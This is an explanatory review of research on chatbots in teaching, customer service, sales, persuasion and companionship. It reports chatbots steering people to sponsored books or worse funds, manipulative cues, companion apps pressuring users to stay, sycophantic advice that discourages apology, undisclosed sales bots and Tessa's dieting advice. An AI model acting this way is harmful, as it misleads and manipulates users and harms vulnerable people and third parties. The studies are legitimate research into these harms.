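### Why use and satisfaction are poor evidence of learning

Without a trial, how often students use a teaching chatbot, or how much they like it, can be a misleading measure of whether it works. The Georgia State course trials illustrate the problem with measuring use. Among students with the chatbot, those who texted back at least once finished with grades about 10.9 points higher than those who never did, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in background. Because students chose whether to reply, the chatbot may not have caused that gap.

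About half of the students texted back. If doing so had caused the whole difference, the chatbot group's average grade should have been higher than the control group's by about:

0.5 × 10.9 ≈ 5.5 points

The chatbot's total effect was much smaller, at about 1.8 points, and was not statistically significant. This figure follows from Meyer and colleagues' estimate that extra tutoring added 0.32 points, which was 17.8% of the total. Most of the 10.9 points must therefore reflect the kind of student who answers messages, since students who reply to a text about a quiz were probably going to take it anyway.

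Heavy use can also be a bad sign. A pupil who asks a chatbot for every answer uses it more than one who gets stuck, thinks for ten minutes and asks for a single hint.

Satisfaction surveys have different problems. In the government course, 82% of survey respondents wanted the university to keep the chatbot, but only about half the class responded, and students with weaker school grades were less likely to. The survey also asked whether the chatbot was helpful. A student could truthfully say yes because it saved them from missing a deadline.

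Students are also poor judges of their own learning. The Turkish pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had done worse in the exam, and those who had used the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better. Pupils feel they are making progress when work goes smoothly, even if the chatbot is doing the thinking.

Students can also learn more without becoming more motivated or interested. D'Mello and colleagues describe GazeTutor, a biology tutor that used an eye tracker to detect when students had stopped paying attention. It then told them to look back at the tutor or the picture and repeated what they had missed. In an experiment with 48 learners, students did better on questions that required deeper reasoning when the tutor reacted to their gaze than when it did not, but they reported no more motivation or interest.

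## What have customer-service and sales chatbots changed?

Companies want chatbots to satisfy customers, get them to comply with requests, or sell them something, but a purchase may not benefit the customer. Someone who asks a phone company's chatbot about a broken handset may give the conversation five stars, agree to fill in a survey and take out a new contract, then spend two years paying for data they never use. Trials therefore need to measure satisfaction, compliance, purchase and benefit separately, but most measure only one or two of them.

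Chatbots have raised sales where customers would otherwise have got no answer to their questions. In one experiment, human-like features made customers more willing to do a small favour, but in another they made angry customers less satisfied. When researchers instructed chatbots to promote a product, many more people chose it, even when it was the worse option.

### A small favour before a larger one

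Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested two ways of getting customers to agree to a request: making the chatbot more human-like, and using the foot-in-the-door technique, making a small request first and a larger one once the person has agreed. In a classic 1966 experiment on this technique, psychologists telephoned women with a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked whether researchers could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards. These women were twice as likely to agree as women who got only the large request, perhaps because people like to act consistently with what they have already done.

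In the chatbot experiment, participants asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. One version just answered. The human-like version greeted them, called itself Alex, used the word "I", asked how they were and adapted its reply to their answer. The chatbot then asked whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. Before making this request, it asked some participants for a rating of one to five stars. The table shows how many agreed to the questionnaire.

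| | Plain chatbot | Human-like chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire request only | 63% | 84% |
| Star rating first | 77% | 95% |

Participants felt more social presence with the human-like version, and those who felt more of it agreed more often. The small request did not work detectably better on them, however. Adam and colleagues take this as a sign that people wanted to be consistent for their own sake, not to look consistent to the chatbot.

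The evidence for the small request is weaker than the table suggests, and the request may not have increased agreement at all, because the researchers left out 22 people who refused to give a star rating. People who refuse a small favour often refuse a larger one, and the groups that got only the questionnaire request still included such people. If the groups were about the same size and all 22 would have refused the questionnaire, only about two-thirds of the people asked for a rating first would have agreed to it, compared with about 74% of the others.

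The result for human-like features does not have this problem, but the two versions also worded the request differently. The human-like chatbot, Alex, asked for help to improve itself, while the plain chatbot asked for help to improve the service, so some participants may have agreed as a favour to Alex. The experiment also recorded only whether people clicked "yes", and some customers who agree to a survey will close the window when it appears.

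### Telling customers that the caller is a bot

Adam and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans*, that tested what happens when customers do not know, using real purchases as the outcome. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. According to the trade magazine DOCUMENT Strategy, the bot revealed what it was before, during or after the conversation, or not at all.

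In sales calls, a chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers were not told it was a bot. When they were told before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as when customers weren't told it was a bot. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller among customers who had used AI before and when the disclosure came later. Late disclosure protects sales by withholding a fact that many customers evidently care about.

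Several later studies with language models suggest that the penalty has shrunk or depends on the setting, but none repeats Luo's comparison of selling the same product with and without disclosure. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales chatbot that introduces itself as an AI. On 20 websites that also had staff available to chat, 11.26% of visitors who talked with Javo bought, booked or made a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who talked with staff. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo, and no outside statistician reviewed the results. Visitors could also see before starting a chat whether they would be talking to a person, so the two groups may have differed.

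*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. In the experiments described earlier that did isolate the effect of the AI label, the label helped the AI in Tomaino's debates but counted against it in medical advice.

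The effect of disclosure probably depends on what customers expect of a machine. In 2019 many customers probably knew bots mainly from telephone menus and unwanted calls. Luo found that the penalty for disclosure was smaller among customers with experience of AI. This suggests that the penalty has probably shrunk as more people have come to use chatbots, but measuring by how much would require a new field experiment.

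### Human-like chatbots and angry customers

A name and a face can also count against a chatbot. In *Blame the Bot* (2021), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues asked 201 people to imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. In a version meant to make participants angrier, delivery had also been late and customer service had kept them on hold and passed them around. Participants then used either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a chatbot with a neutral cartoon face that called itself "I". Neither solved the problem, and both ended by saying that a representative would be in touch.

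Angry participants gave Jamie, a human-like chatbot, an average of 2.09 stars out of 5 and the automated centre 2.58. Participants who had read the calmer story gave Jamie 3.44 and the centre 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a parallel experiment with a sad story, participants rated Jamie clearly higher than the centre, at 2.53 stars against 1.90, so a bad mood did not in itself turn people against a human-like chatbot.

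When Crolic and colleagues pretested the two stories, readers rated the anger they would feel at 5.46 out of 7 for the calmer story and 6.06 for the other. The experiment therefore compared annoyed customers with slightly more annoyed ones, and it is a little surprising that such a small difference reversed the effect.

Crolic and colleagues also analysed records from a telecommunications company whose chatbot had a female cartoon character, a name, and a web page about her likes and dislikes. Every customer got the same chatbot, so the researchers used how often a customer typed its name as a rough substitute for human-likeness. Among customers whose messages contained angry words, those who used the name more gave lower ratings. Among customers who showed no anger, use of the name made no detectable difference. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because customers rated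 only 34,639 of the 461,689 conversations, and an angry person who types a chatbot's name may be using it sarcastically.

Crolic and colleagues propose that a human-like chatbot raises expectations which it then fails to meet. Suppose satisfaction depends on how far a service falls short of what the customer expected. A customer who expects help worth 5 out of 10 from an automated centre and gets help worth 4 has a shortfall of 1. If the same customer expects 7 from the chatbot Jamie, which seems able to understand and plan, the same help leaves a shortfall of 3. Anger makes this worse because angry people look for somebody to blame, and a chatbot with a name and a face is easier to blame than a menu. Sad people are less inclined to retaliate.

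Three further experiments fit this account. The effect disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem, and when the researchers lowered people's expectations of it beforehand. In another experiment, angry customers who had dealt with the human-like chatbot also said they were less likely to buy from the company again, though the experiment did not measure actual purchases. One recommendation in the American Marketing Association's *When humanlike chatbots miss the mark in customer service interactions* (2021) is that such chatbots play down their abilities. It gives the example of the messaging service Slack, whose chatbot described itself as a simple bot with only a few tricks.

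The account also helps to explain why human-like features worked for Adam and colleagues. Their chatbot answered an easy question, and nobody had a reason to be angry. A bank might therefore get good results from Alex on its page about using cards abroad but bad results on its complaints page.

Sympathetic wording could raise expectations in the same way. A chatbot that writes "I completely understand how upsetting this is" implies that it has understood, so the customer may feel misled if it then asks again for the order number. This goes beyond the evidence, though, because Jamie differed from the automated centre in its name, face and use of "I", but its messages were no more sympathetic.

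### Answering shoppers' questions

Shoppers who ask about a product want an answer more than sympathy. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report experiments on a large shopping platform that sells to more than 100 countries. The platform kept its few human agents for problems after a purchase, so customers who asked a question before buying normally got an automatic message that no service was available. For two months in 2023, the platform gave a generative chatbot to two-thirds of 44,614 such customers and the usual message to the rest.

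The chatbot raised the share of customers who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.4%, or one extra buyer for every 76 customers. Average spending per customer, including those who bought nothing, rose by 16.3% (confidence interval roughly 5% to 28%), from about $1.68 to $1.95. Buyers did not spend detectably more each, so the gain came from people who would otherwise have left without buying.

A message saying that nobody is available may put customers off, which would exaggerate the chatbot's effect, so the platform also compared the chatbot with human agents. The chatbot alone did about as well. Customers who had the chatbot with human agents as a backup spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from getting an answer at all, which a chatbot can give at any hour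 in any language.

Fang and colleagues could not see the conversations because the platform kept them confidential, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot mostly supplied information, such as whether a charger fits a European socket, or mostly persuaded people to buy. Two of the researchers had worked for the platform as consultants, and a third was an employee.

The researchers looked at returns over the following year and at ratings to judge whether the purchases served the customers. Returns did not rise, and the share of good ratings went up slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. If the chatbot had been misleading many customers, returns would probably have risen. However, the average order was worth about $27, and many people will keep a disappointing item at that price to avoid the trouble of returning it. Fang and colleagues accept that returns may understate dissatisfaction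 for this reason.

Even an honest shopping assistant might lead customers to a worse choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers an assistant that correctly identifies the two best products for a customer and shows them side by side. The comparison can draw the customer's attention to the differences between them. For example, a shopper who would be happiest with the cheaper of two kettles might notice the extra settings on the more expensive one and buy that instead. An AI agent that bought the best kettle for the shopper would avoid this problem, but whether shoppers gained overall would also depend on how companies changed their prices in response.

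### Offering help unasked

The customers in Fang's study had already asked for help. Many shops instead have a chatbot start the conversation, which might reach people who are about to leave or irritate people who want to be left alone. Trials have included chatbots that do this, but have not measured its effect separately.

In Tannenbaum's trial, Javo greeted visitors after they had spent 25 seconds on a product page, at most once per visit. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher than on the same sites without a chatbot (confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). But visitors in the comparison group had neither the greeting nor a chatbot to talk to, so the increase could have come from either. A third group got the same greeting from a chatbot that ran on a general-purpose language model, and Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than this version. Taken together, the two figures imply that the general-purpose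 version earned about 6% less than having no chatbot:

1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94

The loss may not be real, because the uncertainty is large. If it is real, the greeting alone cannot have produced Javo's gain, since both chatbots used it. The revenue figures are also provisional, because the trial's plan was to subtract refunds made up to 30 October and the paper appeared before then.

Fang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of unprompted message, the marketing notifications that appear on a customer's phone. On the day they analysed, all 13.7 million customers in the experiment got notifications, and about 40% of one group got versions that AI had written to appeal more to individuals. The share of customers who bought something was 3% higher in that group as a whole. Since only about 0.16% of customers bought anything, this amounts to one extra buyer for every 21,000 people, and total sales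 did not change detectably. Because no group went without notifications, the experiment could not show the effect of sending them, only the effect of changing their wording.

Neither trial measured whether customers felt in control. Tannenbaum counted complaints, which were about as rare with Javo (0.18 per 1,000 visitors) as without it (0.20). But few people bother to complain about a greeting they can close. Some shoppers would probably dislike the interruption, as the office workers in Chaves and Gerosa's survey did. A shop could test this by giving everyone the same chatbot and letting it speak first to a random half of them.

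### Steering shoppers to sponsored books

Javo and the platform's chatbot sold their own sites' products. A general shopping assistant can also earn money by favouring whichever seller pays for promotion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested how far such promotion can shift people's choices. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the rest. A participant who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

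The last column of the table shows how well participants spotted the promotion. It gives the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
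| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Shopping by conversation made little difference in itself. The large shift came when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and it was similar for all five language models they tried. The models gave a sponsored book about 67 more words than the others, and often attached warnings or reservations to the others. The more a model talked down the alternatives, the more likely the conversation was to end with a sponsored choice. That link may not be causal, because the models generated these tactics in response to each reader. Still, a reader who watches for exaggerated praise could easily miss faint praise of the other books.

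The labels lowered the share who chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so labels could have a moderate benefit or none, but they clearly did not bring the share back to anywhere near 20%. The researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, which makes this comparison slightly less reliable than the others.

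To see whether people valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered them $1 in place of it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had produced real conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, which suggests that few were very attached to their choice, however they had made it.

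When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh, in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. It barely changed among people who had used the search engine. People who shopped with a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

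### Steering investors to the worse fund

Greubel and colleagues, at the University of Bayreuth, designed a choice with a right answer, unlike the choice of a book, which depends on the reader's taste. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%.

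What an investor keeps is proportional to the amount left after both fees, whatever the index does. For someone who invests 100 units each time:

Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 ≈ 89.2

Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 ≈ 91.2

Fund B is therefore better. For someone who invests 45 units, the same calculation gives 39.1 for Fund A and 37.8 for Fund B. Fund A is better below about 67 units, and Fund B is better above that. Few people would work this out unprompted. Of the participants who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

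Other participants got advice from a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or from another participant acting as an adviser. The adviser was randomly assigned a fund to promote. The table shows how many people chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
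| Human adviser on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The same chatbot could thus prevent a mistake or cause one, depending on its instructions. Greubel and colleagues told participants that the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose, and expected this to make them warier of the bank's chatbot. The disclosure made no detectable difference, but it did not say which fund would earn the bonus. An investor who knows only that the adviser has an interest cannot tell whether to discount the advice or follow it. The "Sponsored" labels did identify the product, but they had not helped much either.

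The human advisers had no training in finance. In a smaller experiment, participants who said they worked as financial advisers did better than the untrained advisers, but not as well as the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues found that humans and the chatbot used similar arguments, such as pointing to the fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often. They attribute part of the chatbot's lead to arguing more persuasively. However, GPT-5 mini both wrote the chatbot's advice and scored the persuasiveness of the arguments, so its scores may have been biased towards its own style.

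With average returns, choosing the worse fund cost a participant who invested everything only about 6p, so many may have accepted the advice because it saved effort. Someone choosing a fund for retirement has more reason to check the fees. But the calculation is no easier with larger amounts, and Greubel and colleagues point out that a small difference in yearly fees can take a large part of a person's savings over 30 years.

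## When does a chatbot's influence harm the user?

A chatbot that persuades an investor to choose the worse of two funds leaves the investor poorer, even if everything it wrote about the fund was true. Another chatbot might invent a coming crash to frighten someone into choosing the better fund. That person gains money but has no fair chance to weigh the choice. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the lost money an outcome harm and the scare tactic a process harm.

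A developer can check a chatbot for manipulative language before releasing it, but can only find out later which users have ended up worse off. The DeepMind researchers tested whether manipulative language reliably changes people's minds. If it did, counting it would give an early warning of bad outcomes.

### Nine experiments with invented funds and supplements

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one on each of three topics (public policy, finance and health) in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer the riskier of two funds. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques with half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

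It would be unethical to harm participants on purpose, so the researchers made the decisions seem real without leaving anyone worse off. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and give up part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra $1 on their investment plan, knowing that the dollar might double, stay the same or halve. In the health experiments, they could ask to consult an adviser and trade some of their bonus for a few days' supply of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, as participants learned at the end.

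The table shows the share of people who did each thing, calculated from the published counts. The rows on switching include only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot.

| Subject | What participants did | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
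| | Gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Staked the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| | Asked to consult an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots had their largest effects in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund, 17% moved much further towards it after reading the cards, compared with 42% after talking to the chatbot that had only a goal and 49% after talking to the manipulative one. The extra dollar went into whatever plan people had chosen, so the rise in staking shows that they had become more willing to act, not that they obeyed the chatbot.

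In public policy, both chatbots changed more opinions and won more signatures than the cards, but the difference in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. In health, only the manipulative chatbot got more people to switch, and neither chatbot detectably changed what people did. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and not very helpful, perhaps because the model's safeguards made its responses cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they were written as reviews by other users.

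Results from one country did not generalise well to another. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit to an action on policy and health, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. A test of opinions alone would have missed the difference in commitment to action.

The experiments measured influence more than harm, because neither of the two funds or the two supplements was clearly the wrong choice. The Bayreuth experiment gives better evidence that a chatbot can leave people worse off, because one of its funds was worse than the other, though the sums were tiny.

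### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

To measure process harm, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the one given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how many opinions they changed or how many people acted.

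One likely reason is that both versions also gave ordinary arguments, which can change opinions without appeals to guilt or fear. Another is that some cues may put people off. Participants changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. A simple count of cues combines those linked to less change with those linked to more.

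These links do not establish which cues work, because a chatbot may use guilt only after someone has started resisting. The count is also uncertain. The model that did the checking was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set.

Counting cues can still reveal a process harm, since 8.8% of replies were manipulative even when nobody had asked for manipulation. But halving that share would not necessarily make the chatbot half as influential. The manipulative version had a larger effect on some beliefs about finance and health, so the cues may matter more in some subjects than in others. The researchers could not check this because they counted cues only in the policy conversations.

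### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In the DeepMind experiments, somebody had chosen how the chatbot should influence users. A chatbot can also affect its users in ways nobody planned, for example by being so friendly that they become attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

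Researchers first found a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 that accompanied relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or showing an interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. Users could not undo the change by asking the chatbot to behave differently, as they might have if the researchers had used a written instruction.

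The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants discussed personal and emotional matters and others discussed politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

On the first day, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had come to find the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

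Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of a daily routine. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

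At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were about half as high among people who had only one conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. This suggests that repeated use creates some attachment, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The relationship-seeking versions did not produce more goodbyes on average than the avoiding ones, so warmth was not clearly responsible. However, the relationship-seeking versions did increase people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points.

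Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the study sorted everyone into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, and ordinary variation in people's answers would put some of them in this group. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was about one more for every 11 who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

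The effects were strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and extreme warmth put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the level that had the largest effects. This could have happened without developers intending it, because they often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and warmth is most appealing in the first conversation.

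A chatbot's memory seems to matter less than repeated use. Kirk and colleagues found that letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations mostly had no effect. In the five-day study of relationship advice described earlier, Akbulut and colleagues found that people's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

### Pleas to stay

Some companion apps, which offer users a virtual friend or partner, pressure people who try to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye.

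In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, some claimed to need them, and some described grabbing them by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is the well-being app from the student trial described earlier. None of its 200 replies pressured the user, so the pressure is avoidable. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the other companies had designed it or it had emerged from training.

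One experiment tested whether a chatbot can keep users talking by pressuring them when they say goodbye. After talking with a chatbot for 15 minutes, 1,161 American adults sent a farewell and received either an ordinary goodbye or one of five kinds of pressure to stay. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. The table shows the average result for each type of reply.

| The chatbot's reply to a farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
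|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Claimed to need the user | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complained that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Described grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Many others were just being polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 43% of people had replied courteously and 75% had repeated that they wanted to leave. One person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Some people evidently still feel they should be polite to a chatbot that begs them to stay, even if the politeness that Nass's group reported towards desktop computers may have faded.

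The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect did not depend on a bond built up over time. It also carried the least risk for the company. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react. The clinging and grabbing replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it, but the hint was no worse than a neutral goodbye. Companies that respond only to complaints would therefore drop the crudest tactics but keep the hint, which was the most effective.

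This is clear evidence of a process harm, since the replies worked against what people had just said they wanted. The measured outcome was small, at most about 80 extra seconds. People also said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across the three sets of records that De Freitas and colleagues examined. The effect of this pressure on someone who uses such an app every night for a year is unknown.

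### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also harm users by agreeing with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people ask for advice about a quarrel and the chatbot tells them they were right.

Leading chatbot models often take a user's side when other people think the user is wrong. In one study, 11 models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

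In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a past quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half used a version that endorsed their actions, and half used one that did not. Those who used the endorsing version were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point.

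The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. Willingness to make amends fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Although participants wrote these letters for researchers, the letters are closer to real apologies than ratings are.

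These judgements depended on whether the reply took the person's side. A warm, human-like tone made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI, although they trusted it less than advice they believed came from a human.

The experiments compared flattering advice with critical advice, but not with neutral advice. Cheng and colleagues found that readers tended to take supposedly neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show how much the effects of flattery and criticism differ, but not how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. People who talked to nobody might fall anywhere between the two groups.

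Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never spoke to the chatbot and doesn't get an apology. The user is unlikely to notice a problem. Participants rated the flattering advice as better, trusted it more and were more willing to seek it again, so a developer who relied on users' ratings would have reason to make a chatbot more flattering.

### Diet tips from an eating-disorder chatbot

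The chatbot Tessa shows how advice that is harmless to most people can endanger the people a service is meant to help. Psychologists developed it to help prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. It offered eight conversations of about ten minutes each on subjects such as thin-body ideals, binge eating and exercise. According to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, the programme reduced at-risk women's concerns about their weight and shape.

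In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its telephone helpline and promoting the chatbot Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, tried it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her to aim to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Counting calories and aiming for weight loss can make an eating disorder worse, even though many doctors would give similar advice to an overweight patient.

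NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent in screenshots. The psychologists had built and tested a version with prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had since added a feature that let the chatbot generate new answers. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said that nobody had told it and that it would never have agreed. The published evidence of benefit came from an earlier version than the one Maxwell used.

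Generated text may not explain all of Tessa's inappropriate replies. Months earlier, another specialist had complained that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass said the recommendation was scripted, but the psychologists denied having written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the original Tessa was not purely scripted, because an algorithm chose among its replies. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities.

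The danger to Tessa's users was the possible effect of advice that the chatbot gave openly and that its designers had not intended. Nobody seems to have tried to manipulate the users. The size of the harm is unknown. Maxwell was testing the chatbot, and Michigan Public's report does not identify anyone who followed the chatbot's diet tips.

### Many users benefit, and attachment can be healthy

Defenders of companion and self-help chatbots can point to benefits as well as the absence of measured harm. The trials described earlier found modest average reductions in depression, and loneliness fell faster among students who had the Flourish app. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking with an AI companion can reduce loneliness, apparently because people feel heard. An app may comfort users during a conversation and still pester them when they try to leave, so this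 finding is consistent with their results on farewells.

One could argue that attachment is an ordinary part of life. Kirk and colleagues themselves point out that excitement fades in good marriages and friendships while attachment deepens. On this view, sadness at losing a chatbot is a harm only if the attachment makes something else worse, such as the user's mood, sleep or friendships.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Kirk and colleagues' own trial. After four weeks, people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots had the same emotional health on average, measured by questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in loneliness and social connectedness was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10), if anything in favour of the relationship-seeking chatbots. The sample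 was large and resembled the British population, and these intervals rule out all but a very small average harm from a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot.

People who discussed emotional matters with a chatbot for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations took the place of something more useful rather than doing damage themselves.

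In the same trial, the warm versions did not improve users' health on average either, which counts against the claim that attachment to a chatbot brings the benefits of friendship. Serious harm to a few people might also not show up in the average. If one user in 100 got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for this trial to detect. Lawsuits against chatbot companies have followed the deaths of users, some of them young. The trial offers little reassurance about people at such risk, because its participants were adults who talked for a few minutes a day under supervision.

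### What the law reaches

The EU and several American states have written rules with such cases in mind. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if the company did not intend it. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

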